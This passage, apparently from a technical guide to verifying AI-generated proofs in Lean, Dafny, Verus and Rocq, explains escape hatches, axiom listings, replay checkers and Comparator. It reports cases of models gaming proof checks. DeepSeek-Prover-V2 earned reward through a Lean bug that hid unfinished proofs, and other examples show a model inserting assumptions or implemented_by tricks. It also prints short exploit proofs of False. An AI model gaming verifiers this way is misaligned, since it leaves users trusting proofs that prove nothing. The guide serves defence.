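Di and colleagues look for `assume`, `admit`, `external_body`, `axiom` and `assert(false)`. The last is not really an escape hatch, because Verus has to prove an assertion. It can prove `false` only at a point that no execution reaches or where the assumptions already contradict each other. A successful `assert(false)` would be alarming at the start of a function, but it is normal in a proof by contradiction, where one supposes the opposite of the goal and derives `false`. Rejecting every new `assert(false)`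 therefore discards some valid proofs. Di and colleagues could tolerate that loss because they were filtering millions of generated programs for a training set. Someone deciding whether to accept a single result would do better to read the proof around the assertion.

The harness should compare where each marker stands and what it assumes, not just count the markers. If the task's own proof contains `assume(x > 0)`, the model could change it to `assume(false)` without changing the count. The list of markers also has to be complete for the verifier version in use. For example, Verus also has `assume_specification`, which attaches an assumed contract to a function from outside the verified code, and a search for the whole word `assume` does not match it.

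Bakšys and colleagues apply a simpler version of the rule, file by file. Their validator allows warnings from the two library files, which contain all the approved axioms. In the problem file, it rejects any `assume`, any `:axiom` attribute, and any warning or error. Rejecting all warnings there is a useful backup because it can catch constructs that nobody thought to list.

None of these checks examines the assumptions already in the task, so if an approved axiom is false, every model may still use it. The rule also needs an original to compare with. When a user asks for a program in plain language and the model returns the contract, code and proof together, every marker in the file is new, and the user has to consider each one.

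### What it takes to remove assumptions

In *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026) counted the assumptions left in several verified Rust versions of a doubly linked list, in which each node records the nodes before and after it. The version they studied most stores the nodes in an array, and the nodes refer to each other by index. It is hard to verify in Verus because whether one node is valid depends on the entire chain.

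The first version, written by hand, had weak contracts that covered little more than index bounds. It needed three unproved lemmas and nine `assume` statements to the effect that every node stays reachable after an operation. A second version aimed to prove a stronger property, that following the links from either end of the list leads to the other end. It had six `assume` statements and two unproved lemmas, but it left out deletion and all insertion except at the back.

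Claude then generated a far more ambitious version, with all eight list operations and an invariant made up of twelve conditions. It started with 75 `assume` statements and ended with 11:

- Adding explicit conditions to the invariant and proving five new lemmas removed 17 assumptions that the chain contains no cycles.
- Another 44 went, largely because the proof began to save facts in time. When an operation changes the list, Verus drops much of what it knew about the previous state. The new proof stored the guarantees of each linking step in ghost variables before the next step ran. A stronger postcondition for the routine that allocates nodes also helped.
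- The last three went when the proof named specific values with the required properties.

Verus reported 45 items verified and no errors while the file still contained the 11 assumptions. All of them concern the same gap, between counting links along the chain and counting positions in the abstract list that the contracts describe, and Claude could not close it. The work took a couple of hours of model time, and the user had to keep pointing out things the proof had omitted.

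Antoneac and colleagues turned these lessons into a "skill", a folder of instructions, proof patterns and templates that a coding agent loads before it starts. They then ran several agents with it, asking for a proof of the chain property:

| List implementation | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | Lines | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Array with indices | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 612 | 10 |
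| Array with indices | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 2,259 | 50 |
| Array with indices | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 1,539 | 40 |
| Array with indices | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 1,122 | 20 |
| Rust's standard list | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 485 | 10 |
| SlotMap (a keyed store) | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 762 | 10 |

Claude 4.8 proved the chain property without assumptions in both runs, so most of the 46 assumptions in the Codex run probably stand in for steps that could be proved. The complete proofs are two and a half to nearly four times as long as the Codex proof and took four to five times as long to produce.

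The skill's contribution is less clear because the models changed along with the instructions. With the skill, Claude 4.6 left 18 assumptions and one axiom, more than the 11 left in the earlier session, which aimed at a larger invariant. With so few runs, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

The number of `assume` statements can mislead. The two versions in the bottom rows have none, but they trust the operations of the underlying list without proof, and Antoneac and colleagues say that the version for Rust's standard list cannot expose bugs in the implementation. The Claude 4.6 run on the array version has only one axiom, but it has a serious gap because the agent marked `link`, the function that connects the nodes, as `external_body`. A reviewer learns more by checking which functions the trusted facts cover than by counting the facts.

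### When a declared assumption is acceptable

An assumption is reasonable when the program's text doesn't determine whether it is true and someone can check it another way. Ada has a construct for this. Sourceware's *Pragma Assume* gives the example of code that relies on a certain integer type having at least 64 bits. The type's size depends on the compiler and the machine, so no proof about the program could establish it, but a reader can look it up and the program can test it when it runs.

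Dafny has a similar option, the keyword `expect`. The verifier assumes the condition, as it does with `assume`, but the compiler adds a test that halts the program if the condition is false. If the body of `Sort` had been `expect Sorted(a);`, the program still would not have sorted anything, but it would have halted at the first unsorted array, and the user would have found out.

Contracts for outside code are often unavoidable and easy to get wrong. The Dafny manual lists two common mistakes: forgetting to declare what the code may read or modify, and forgetting that a Dafny function must always return the same result for the same inputs. If someone declares an external random-number generator as a function, Dafny can prove that two successive calls return the same number, and other proofs may then depend on that result.

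Assumptions about the program's own logic deserve more suspicion, because a proof should be possible. Bakšys and colleagues later proved 128 of the 160 lemmas they had marked as axioms. Dafny accepted an empty proof for 58 of these. A language model wrote the other 70 proofs, and Dafny checked them. Most of the remaining axioms define functions that have no other definition, which is a better reason to use an axiom.

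A reviewer can try something similar by changing each `assume` to `assert` and running the verifier again. An older version of Dafny had an option, `/noCheating:1`, that did this for a whole file, according to its documentation at linuxmanpag.es. In `Sort`, the altered line fails at once. A success means the assumption was unnecessary, but a failure does not show that the assumption is false, since the solver may only need more help.

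Whether an assumption is acceptable can also depend on what the user wants to know. Eight axioms about how Rust's standard linked list behaves may be reasonable for verifying a program that uses the list, but not for verifying the list itself, because they assume what the proof is supposed to show.

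## Listing the axioms and trusted code a proof rests on

A search for escape hatches covers only the files that someone thinks to search. A proof about `sort` may depend, through several other lemmas, on one that the author of an imported library left unfinished. A proof assistant can still find this gap because it stores each finished proof as a term that names every lemma the proof uses.

### Tracing a theorem's dependencies

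Suppose a Lean theorem `sort_correct` uses a lemma `sort_perm`, which states that sorting only rearranges the list. That lemma uses another lemma, `swap_perm`, whose proof is `sorry`. Lean's editor still shows blue double check marks beside `sort_correct`, because the kernel accepted its proof taking the lemmas as given. Lean's guide to validating proofs warns that the marks appear even when a dependency contains `sorry`.

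The command `#print axioms sort_correct` looks further. It starts from the theorem, collects every name in its statement and proof, looks up what stands behind each name, and repeats this until it finds nothing new. It then prints the axioms it met on the way:

```
'sort_correct' depends on axioms: [propext, sorryAx, Quot.sound]
```

Lean replaces every `sorry`, and any proof that fails with an error, with the axiom `sorryAx`. It appears here because something that `sort_correct` depends on is unfinished. The output doesn't show which lemma that is, so the reader has to run the command on `sort_perm` and then on `swap_perm` to find it.

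Tracing the axioms a proof uses works better than searching the source text. A macro or a renamed import can't hide an axiom, because Lean resolves both before it builds the term. The list correctly omits any axiom that the file declares but `sort_correct` never uses. The trace also covers definitions, so a `sorry` inside `sort` would show up.

### Reading Lean's list

Three axioms are standard in Lean, and most serious proofs use at least one of them:

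- `propext` makes two propositions equal if each implies the other.
- `Classical.choice` supplies an element of any type that has one. Lean uses it to derive the rule that every proposition is either true or false.
- `Quot.sound` applies when a definition treats different objects as the same. For example, one can define multisets as lists whose order doesn't matter, and this axiom then makes 1, 2 and 2, 1 the same multiset.

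According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's language manual, these three axioms are known to be consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from them. A simple theorem may need none, in which case Lean prints that it "does not depend on any axioms".

Any other name needs an explanation. If it is a custom axiom, the theorem holds only if that axiom is true. The list gives only the axiom's name, and an axiom called `list_length_nonneg` could state `False`, so the reader has to look up the statement and decide whether to believe it.

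The listing can also be incomplete. It missed the gap in a proof by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the next section describes.

### Counterparts in Rocq, Dafny and Verus

In Rocq (formerly Coq), the command `Print Assumptions` displays all the axioms, parameters and variables that a theorem depends on, according to *Commands* in the Coq reference manual. If there are none, it prints "Closed under the global context". Rocq normally hides the inside of a finished proof from later proofs, but according to Rocq's source documentation, `Print Assumptions` searches hidden proofs too, so it also lists any axioms they use.

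The underlying list also records safety checks that somebody switched off, such as the termination check from the previous section's table. The wording can be confusing because coq-serapi, a package that lets other programs communicate with Coq, prints "is positive" both for a datatype that skipped its check and for a recursive function that skipped the termination check. Both times, it means Coq assumed something without checking it.

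Dafny produces no proof term to trace, so its command `dafny audit` inspects the source instead. Dafny's manual lists what it reports:

- declarations marked `{:axiom}` or `{:verify false}`
- external routines that have a contract
- definitions that contain an `assume` statement
- declarations with a postcondition but no body
- loops and `forall` statements without a body
- methods marked `decreases *`, which may run forever

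The audit would therefore flag the `Sort` method that assumed its own postcondition and the bodiless lemma `AnyFact`. It covers the whole program rather than one theorem and does not show which routines depend on which assumption. The manual's list omits `{:only}` and the assignment `y :| assume y in Y`, so it is worth checking whether the installed version flags them.

The command returns exit code 0 even when it has findings, so a harness must read the report. With `--compare-report`, the command fails if the new report differs from a stored one. Users can therefore approve the assumptions in the original task once and then reject any candidate that changes them.

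The audit only parses and type-checks, which leaves a gap when a program has several files. Suppose the model puts this lemma in a second file and includes it from the first:

```
lemma AnyFact()
  ensures false
{ }
```

Dafny would reject the empty proof if it checked it, but by default it does not verify included files. Nothing in the lemma would trigger an audit report either, since it has a body and no suspicious attribute. According to the manual, a program is verified only when Dafny has verified every file, with consistent options and no unproven assumptions. To verify every file, the user can name them all on the command line or use `--verify-included-files`, which an older copy of the Dafny guide describes.

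The Verus guide page *Assumptions and trusted components* lists the constructs that introduce assumptions but gives no command for collecting them, so a reviewer has to search the source. The attribute `external`, which makes Verus ignore an item, needs particular care. Verified code cannot call an `external` function directly, but it can call a wrapper marked `external_body`, whose unproved contract is then an assumption about the function inside. `external` can also hide a claim made to the Rust compiler, such as that a type is safe to pass between threads. Verus relies on the compiler for some of these properties and does not check the claim itself.

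### Letting compiled code settle a proof step

Some proofs are mostly calculation. For example, one can prove that a large number is prime by running a primality test that has been proved correct. Lean's tactic `decide` runs such a test inside the logic, unfolding definitions step by step, which can be very slow. The tactic `native_decide`, also written `decide +native`, compiles the test to machine code and runs it. If the answer is "true", Lean adds that result as an axiom, and the kernel never repeats the calculation. Models also use this tactic, and the section on how often they take shortcuts includes a count.

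Native evaluation is sound only if the compiled code agrees with the logical definition. Lean programmers often write a function twice, with a simple definition to reason about and a faster one to run. The attributes `implemented_by` and `extern` make the compiler use the fast version, and Lean does not check that the two agree. An example adapted from Carneiro (2023), in *soundness bug*, a discussion on Lean's forum, shows the danger:

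```
def six : Nat := 6

@[implemented_by six]
def zero : Nat := 0

theorem by_logic : zero = 0 := rfl
theorem by_running : zero = 6 := by native_decide
```

In the logic, `zero` is 0, but `implemented_by` makes the compiler substitute `six` when the program runs, so native evaluation "proves" that `zero` is 6. Together, the two theorems give 0 = 6, a contradiction from which anything can be proved. Carneiro (2025) writes in *ofReduceBool and all that* that every `implemented_by` is effectively an axiom once a proof uses native evaluation, and that users are then trusting "an unbounded set of extensions to the compiler".

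Trusting compiled code is easier to defend in some cases, such as the tactic `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width binary numbers. These facts often come up in low-level code. The tactic sends the problem to an outside solver and uses compiled Lean code to check the certificate the solver returns. Users therefore have to trust the checking code and the compiler, but not the solver. Lean's guide calls such uses generally trustworthy because the extra trusted code is fixed and vetted. A bare `native_decide` has no such limit because the candidate can supply the code that runs.

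### A short proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's complete Lean proof is 13 million lines long. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* presented a “proof” short enough to fit in a screenshot, with the blue check marks beside it. The security company had found a bug in Lean while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method.

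The bug was in `String.Pos.Raw.extract`, a function in Lean's own library that cuts a piece out of a string. The false proof goes as follows:

1. It takes the string "a truly marvelous proof" and asks for a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position.
2. By the logical definition, the result is the empty string. Ordinary evaluation proves this.
3. The compiled version returns the entire original string. Native evaluation "proves" that the piece is "a truly marvelous proof".
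4. The empty string therefore equals a string that isn't empty. This is a contradiction, and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from it like anything else.

For the theorem, named `flt` in the file, Lean lists the three standard axioms and a fourth, `flt._native.native_decide.ax_1_1`. The fourth name shows that `native_decide` asserted a result during the proof, and that result is false. Trail of Bits stress that the kernel had no bug here. It correctly checked a proof that relied on a false axiom, and the user could see that axiom in the list.

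The bug affected all stable versions up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the related memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the mismatch itself within five days. The file's author planted the mismatch in the `zero` example, but this one came with Lean, so inspecting the candidate for `implemented_by` would not have found it. Rejecting the unfamiliar axiom would have been enough to block the proof.

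### Why to list what is permitted

A harness that looks for native evaluation by name has to keep up with Lean's versions:

| Lean version | How native evaluation appears in the axiom list |
|---|---|
| Before 4.2.0 | Sometimes not at all |
| 4.2.0 to 4.28 | `Lean.ofReduceBool` and usually `Lean.trustCompiler` |
| 4.29 onwards | One axiom per computation, with `_native` in its name |

The first row comes from a bug that Carneiro reported in October 2023. His program read a random byte and returned true if the byte was at least 128. One theorem used native evaluation to prove that the result was false, and another used it to prove that the result was true. Each proof worked half the time, so about one attempt in four produced a contradiction, and Lean reported that the contradiction did not depend on any axioms. The developers added the axiom `trustCompiler` so that Lean would list the dependency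 on native evaluation. The first draft of this axiom stated `False`, and Carneiro soon noticed that "the robots have discovered that this axiom is very effective". The developers then changed it to a true statement.

Lean's axiom collector did not follow references from one axiom to another, so according to Lean's release notes, `trustCompiler` could be missing from the list for a theorem proved by `native_decide`. Such a theorem also used `ofReduceBool` directly, so a harness that rejected all unfamiliar axiom names should still have caught it.

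The latest change dates from February 2026. *Heads up* (Breitner, 2026) announced that the tactic would run the computation itself and assert the result as a separate axiom. Each axiom now shows exactly which result the proof takes on trust, and a user can click through to the line that introduced it. But a harness that banned only `Lean.trustCompiler` would have accepted the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean 4.33.1. Lean 4.35 removed the name `Lean.trustCompiler` entirely.

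The safer rule is to permit only `propext`, `Classical.choice`, `Quot.sound` and any axioms the task supplies. This also excludes custom axioms the model adds, whatever it names them. Comparator works this way.

The rule is hard to apply for someone who accepts `bv_decide`, because the new axiom names vary from theorem to theorem. Permitting every name that contains `_native.bv_decide` would be risky, since a model could presumably declare its own axiom under such a name. Reading each of these axioms to confirm that the tactic produced it would be better, as would asking for a proof without native evaluation.

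### Code that no axiom list shows

An axiom list covers only what a proof uses, and the compiled program can contain other code. In the example above, `by_logic` proves that `zero` is 0 and has a clean axiom list, but a compiled program that prints `zero` will print 6. In the sorting task, a model could similarly write a correct `sort`, give a valid proof of the theorem, and attach `implemented_by` to make the compiler use a function that returns the list unchanged. A reviewer therefore has to search for `implemented_by` and `extern` even when no proof uses native evaluation.

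Code can also sit outside the proofs without any attempt to cheat, as it did in lean-zip. Ten AI agents wrote this Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library, and proved theorems about it. In a May 2026 talk, de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, said that the AI had "proved the code correct". Leo de Moura is Lean's chief architect. With shorter names, the main theorem states that

```
decompress (compress data level) = .ok data
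```

for any data smaller than 1,024³ bytes (about a gigabyte) and every compression level. In other words, compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original. Further proofs cover parts of the process, including the DEFLATE compression method, Huffman coding and the CRC32 checksum.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026) describes a test of the library that Kiran Gopinathan ran in April 2026. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation so that a Claude agent would not give up on learning that the code was verified. Claude then ran 16 fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of altered inputs and watch for crashes. After about 19 hours and nearly 106 million runs, the test had found two faults.

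One was in `Archive.lean`, the module that opens ZIP files. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed contents, and the module requested that much memory without comparing the recorded size with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. The standard `unzip` program checks the recorded size first. No theorem in lean-zip referred to this module.

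The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every compiled Lean program. To create an array of n bytes, the runtime requests 24 + n bytes of memory, the extra 24 being for bookkeeping. A 64-bit computer keeps only the remainder after division by 2⁶⁴, so if n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) ≡ 23 (mod 2⁶⁴)

The runtime then reserves about 23 bytes, and a file-reading function may write far more than that into the space. Such overflows can let an attacker corrupt a program's memory. When Gopinathan wrote, the bug affected every version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

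Neither fault contradicts the theorem, which treats `compress` and `decompress` as mathematical functions and does not cover opening archives or reserving memory. An axiom listing would not have revealed either fault, because the theorem does not depend on the archive module and the runtime is not part of Lean's logic. Kernel bugs, which a later section covers, do not appear in the listing either.

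The fuzzers found no memory errors in the compiled application code, which is impressive for a compression library. But Lean's design prevents most such errors even without proofs, so the result is only partly due to the proofs. The tools also looked mainly for crashes and memory errors, so they would probably have missed a decompressor that returned the wrong data without crashing. The theorem is much better evidence that the decompressor returns the right data.

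To find unproved code, a reviewer has to start from the program instead of the theorem. They can list the functions that outside input can reach, check which theorems mention each one, and note every place where the program calls C code. In lean-zip, this would have identified `Archive.lean`, which handles untrusted files and has no theorems, and the optional bindings to the original C library, which bypass the verified implementation.

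## Rechecking a proof outside the session that produced it

Lean prints its axiom listing in the same session that runs the candidate's tactics and macros. An accidental or deliberate fault in that session can make its messages wrong too. In one case from 2025, proofs appeared to pass although the kernel had never checked them. Rechecking the finished proof outside the session is safer.

### Proofs that never reached the kernel

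The Chinese company DeepSeek released the theorem-proving model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 at the end of April 2025. In the last stage of training, the model wrote 32 proofs for each theorem, and each proof earned a reward of 1 if Lean verified it and 0 if not (Ren, Shao and colleagues, *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, 2025). The larger version, with 671 billion parameters, solved 49 of the 658 problems in PutnamBench, which are drawn from a difficult American undergraduate competition. The best earlier system in the paper's comparison had solved eight.

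A much smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, solved 13 problems that the large one had not. Its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that converts the size of a set to a natural number. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the model had discovered through training, and printed two of the proofs in an appendix.

The next day, Wang Jingting pointed out in the Lean forum discussion *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025) that both printed proofs used `apply?` and seemed to prove nothing else of substance. `apply?` searches the library for lemmas that might fit the current goal and suggests them to the person writing the proof. If none of them finishes the goal, it fills the gap with `sorry` so that the user can carry on. Lean should then warn that the theorem uses `sorry`, but Lean 4.9, which DeepSeek used, printed no warning for these proofs.

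Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why:

1. Lean has a special kind of `sorry` for places where it has already reported an error. To avoid reporting the same problem twice, it drops later error messages that contain this `sorry`. In Lean 4.9, `apply?` inserted the special kind without reporting anything first.
2. The proof also contained a second mistake. Lean sorts types into levels to avoid paradoxes, and `Cardinal.toNat` brought in a level that the theorem's statement did not mention. Lean does not allow this, so it stopped processing the theorem.
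3. The message about the second mistake contained the special `sorry`, so Lean dropped it.
4. Lean would have warned about the `sorry` and passed the theorem to the kernel in a later step, which it never reached.

The file therefore built without errors, with exit code 0. But Lean had not added the theorem to its environment, the record of everything defined and proved so far. Any later proof that tried to use the theorem would have failed, so Kim Morrison, one of Lean's developers, called this a user-interface bug and not a soundness bug, though "certainly a bad" one.

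Huajian Xin, who worked on the previous version of the model, said that version's checking script relied on Lean's messages and that V2 probably used the same method. If so, these proofs earned the full reward during training.

### How many proofs were affected

Forum users found three faulty proofs among those DeepSeek had published: the two in the appendix and one for miniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems. SafeVerify's developer adapted the checker, one of the two prototypes mentioned earlier, to Lean 4.9 and ran it overnight on all 439 miniF2F proofs DeepSeek had released. One other proof failed at first because the computer ran out of memory, but it passed on a larger machine. The faulty miniF2F proof was in the validation half, so it did not affect the model's main result, 88.9% on the test half.

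George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, ran SafeVerify on the large model's 49 proofs, and all of them passed. Tsoukalas also read the proofs alongside the original problems and found that mistakes in two of the Lean statements made them much too easy. After corrections, the score was 47. Rechecking the proofs could not have revealed these mistakes, because the two proofs were valid proofs of the wrong statements.

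DeepSeek revised its paper in July 2025. According to users in the discussion that Jiang started, the new version acknowledges that the small model passed several PutnamBench problems by using the bug, and says the large model's outputs do not show this behaviour. DeepSeek also removed the faulty miniF2F proof from its download and lowered the validation count by one. SafeVerify's author noticed that the lowered count comes from a table of the large model's results, so the large model had probably used the bug at least once.

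Lean's developers had already removed the bug by version 4.13, through a change that moved the level check to a later point. Zhu then found a variant that still worked in the current version, and the developers fixed it within a few days.

### What would have caught them

In Lean 4.9, `#print axioms` would have exposed the faulty proofs by reporting that the theorem did not exist, not by listing `sorryAx` (Rute, 2025, *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*). A harness that rejected only output containing `sorryAx` would still have accepted the proofs.

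In Lean 4.19 the result is reversed. The faulty miniF2F proof causes a visible error during the build, but because of a different bug, the axiom listing shows no axioms for the theorem. A harness that checked only build messages would have missed the faulty proof in the old version, and one that checked only the axiom listing would have missed it in the new one.

The harness should therefore do more than check that Lean reports no errors. Before it compares the axioms with the permitted ones, it should look up the theorem by name and confirm that it exists. This would also catch an even simpler trick that Morrison mentions, in which a macro redefines the word `theorem` to do nothing, so a file can "prove" anything and still build.

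### Lean's four levels of checking

Lean's guide to validating proofs describes four checks, each of which protects against more than the one before:

| Check | What it does | What it catches in addition | What the user still trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue check marks in the editor, or a build without messages | Shows that the kernel accepted the proof in the current session | Unfinished proofs and faulty tactics | The imported libraries, including their axioms |
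| `#print axioms` | Lists every axiom behind the theorem | `sorry` in a dependency, and custom axioms | The honesty of the libraries' authors |
| lean4checker | Runs the stored proofs through the kernel again | Theorems that the kernel never checked, and errors in how the session kept its records | The format of the compiled files, the meaning of the statement, and the safety of the build |
| Comparator | Builds the candidate in isolation, compares the statement with a trusted copy, and checks the proof again | Altered statements, malformed files and hostile code | The trusted copy, the isolation, the kernel and Comparator itself |

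The third level adds replay. When Lean compiles a file, it stores the definitions, theorems and proof terms in an `.olean` file. lean4checker reads this file in a new process and passes its contents to the kernel, without rerunning the candidate's tactics and macros.

Replay is useful because a Lean file can define its own tactics and commands, which are programs with access to the session's internals. Such a program could add a theorem to the environment without a kernel check, and the rest of the session would treat the theorem as proved. During a replay, the kernel checks the stored proof and rejects it if it is invalid. With the option `--fresh`, lean4checker also replays the imported libraries. Without it, the user can save time by choosing certain libraries to accept as correct without rechecking.

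lean4checker does not know which theorem the user wanted. It accepted the file with DeepSeek's faulty proof because the theorem was not in the compiled file and there was nothing to reject. SafeVerify closes this gap: besides replaying the proof, it compares the theorem with a reference copy and rejects any axiom beyond the standard three. It reported the faulty miniF2F theorem as "not found in submission". It also rejected a test file that changed the notation for square roots so that the square root of 2 was 2.

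Replay does not work for proofs that use native evaluation, because the checkers have no access to Lean's compiler. In May 2025, SafeVerify rejected a proof that 2 + 2 = 4 because it used `native_decide`. Someone who wants a replayable proof has to ask the model to avoid that tactic.

Dafny and Verus produce no proof term to replay, so the closest substitute is to run the verifier again on a clean machine, with options the user has chosen. This guards against a doctored log or a changed setting, but a bug in the verifier will give the same wrong answer both times.

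The guide recommends Comparator only for high-risk cases, such as marketplaces for proofs and competitions with large prizes. But it also counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, and it considers lean4checker sufficient only if the authors are not "very cunningly malicious". Under the guide's own classification, then, an unreviewed generated proof should go through Comparator. The extra work is mostly writing the trusted statement file, which the user needs anyway to know what the model was supposed to prove.

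### How Comparator works

Comparator takes the two files described earlier: Challenge, which contains the trusted statement, and Solution, which contains the candidate's proof. The user also supplies a short settings file that names the theorems to check and the permitted axioms. According to Lean's documentation for the tool, it then goes through these steps:

1. It compiles Challenge in a sandbox, which limits what the process can do to the rest of the computer.
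2. It exports the compiled result to a plain format, again in a sandbox.
3. It compiles and exports Solution in the same way.
4. It compares the theorem statements in the two exports, along with every definition the statements use. It also compares the basic definitions that the kernel treats specially.
5. It checks that the proofs in Solution use only the permitted axioms.
6. It replays the exported Solution through Lean's kernel.

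DeepSeek's faulty proofs would have failed at step 4, because Solution would have contained no theorem with the required name.

The build can run the candidate's own code, so the sandboxing program, landrun, lets the build read the whole file system but write only to the project's build folder and to device files. Henrik Böving, who works on Comparator, says landrun also blocks network access. The last three steps run outside the sandbox, but by then Comparator handles only exported data and no longer runs the candidate's code.

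Comparator can also pass the export to a second kernel, nanoda, which is written in Rust. Lean's guide still describes this as a plan, but the tool's current documentation includes a setting for it. With the setting on, the user no longer has to trust Lean's kernel completely, since a false proof would have to get past both kernels. *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)*, the release notes for that version in The Lean Language Reference, describes a bug in the official kernel that let false proofs through even when people used Comparator, which is a good reason to turn the setting on. The next section covers such bugs. Users must still trust Lean's logic, because every external checker shares it, as *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out.

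Comparator's result also depends on how the user runs it. The user must not compile Solution beforehand, must control Challenge, everything it imports and the project's build settings, and should run Comparator from an unprivileged account. The documented command includes an extra restriction to guard against a known weakness in landrun that Linux 7.1 is due to fix. Anyone who doubts the sandbox can have Solution compiled elsewhere and copy in the finished build folder, provided this does not compromise the machine that does the checking.

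### Why compiled files are a risk

lean4checker and SafeVerify read the compiled files directly, whereas steps 2 and 3 use an export. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, 2026), posted in January 2026, shows the reason for the export. It gives a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem whose axiom listing showed only `propext`. Both lean4checker and SafeVerify accepted the proof, but Comparator rejected it.

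Hanson's file included a small program that gave Lean's kernel a number whose representation in memory was malformed. The kernel's fast built-in arithmetic routines gave two contradictory answers with this number. The compiled file preserved the malformed number exactly, so the replay went wrong in the same way as the original session. Comparator exported it as an ordinary number, and the proof no longer worked.

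Böving thinks this number matters less than the way Lean loads compiled files. Lean copies their contents more or less directly into memory and follows the addresses in them without checking them. An attacker who can put arbitrary data into a program's memory already has much of what they need to take control of it. Lean is built this way for speed, and on the assumption that users are not malicious. Böving doubts that the developers could make the kernel withstand such input, and says the only consistent defence is not to load compiled files from an untrusted source. Böving suspects that Rocq's kernel has a similar weakness.

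SafeVerify's author published a fix within six hours. The tool was already supposed to reject definitions marked `unsafe`, which are exempt from Lean's usual guarantees, but it checked for them after the replay, which had skipped them. It now checks before the replay and catches Hanson's proof. SafeVerify still read compiled files after this fix, so it remained open to other attacks of the kind Böving describes.

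Vlad Tsyrklevich, another participant, asked why anyone outside the AI companies should care whether someone can game a Lean proof, and was more worried about hostile code on reviewers' computers, which the sandbox also helps with. Someone who accepts generated proofs can't easily dismiss the risk of a gamed one. But Hanson wrote this proof deliberately, and a model would be much less likely to come across his method by chance than `apply?`, because the method takes some knowledge of how Lean stores numbers, while `apply?` only has to be tried once in the right place.

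### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Alpöge had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consisted of 175,187 Lean files with about 17 million lines. Nobody could read that much in a day, but by the next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) had certified it as correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics. Their statement rests on four points:

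- The statement is the right one. Mathlib contains a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and number theory have vetted.
- The library compiles. Dozens of people reported that they had compiled it without errors, and they all obtained the same exported proof file.
- The library proves that statement. Volunteers wrote a separate file that imports only Mathlib and states the hypothesis. Comparator and a second tool, con-leche, both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
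- The proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

The first point was easier to settle here than it usually is for software, because a generated program rarely comes with a specification that experts have already examined. Without such a specification, the comparison in the third point is much less useful.

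Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran a separate series of checks. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports the results for the five main theorems, which cover both the original hypothesis and a more general version:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compile everything | All 175,187 files compiled |
| List the axioms | Only the three standard ones |
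| Replay through Lean's kernel | The kernel accepted all 175,187 files |
| Check with nanoda | No errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind the theorems |

Rubinstein also scanned the source for anything that could introduce an unproved assumption, and published the scripts and a log that includes the problems encountered.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished most of the same checks on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) adds a check of the libraries, since Alpöge's proof relies on Mathlib and a doctored copy could have changed what the theorem meant. Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files and 378 files from other libraries with the official versions, and they were identical byte for byte. nanoda checked the full export in less than 28 minutes, which is quick for a proof of this size. The Comparator run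 was still going when Sutherland last updated the page that evening.

Sutherland used Lean 4.33.1, which still had the string bug behind the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the previous section. The axiom list shows no native evaluation, so the Riemann proof cannot have relied on the bug in the same way.

Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a coding agent from the company whose model had found the proof. Other people compiled the library themselves and got the same export file, and anyone with enough computing power can rerun Rubinstein's scripts, so readers don't have to rely on one agent's report.

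Machine checking was well ahead of human understanding of the proof. Rubinstein's guide had reached 265 pages by 22 November, but it still relied on the Lean files for the central inequality, which it reduced to thirteen hypotheses without proving any of them outright. A much shorter Lean version, about 76,000 lines long, appeared on 25 November, and Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too.

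## When the proof checker itself has a bug

Replaying a proof through the kernel helps only if the kernel is correct. A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a proof of something false, and one such proof is enough to make every result untrustworthy. In Lean, the proposition `False` should have no proof, but if a bug allows one, a standard one-line step turns it into a proof of anything else. A model with a proof of `False` could define `sort` to return its list unchanged and still prove that the output is always in order.

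The short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem from Trail of Bits exploited compiled code rather than the kernel, and it left an unfamiliar name in the axiom list. A kernel bug may leave no trace in that list. *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) describes a proof of 0 = 1 for which Lean listed no axioms, even with every kernel check switched on.

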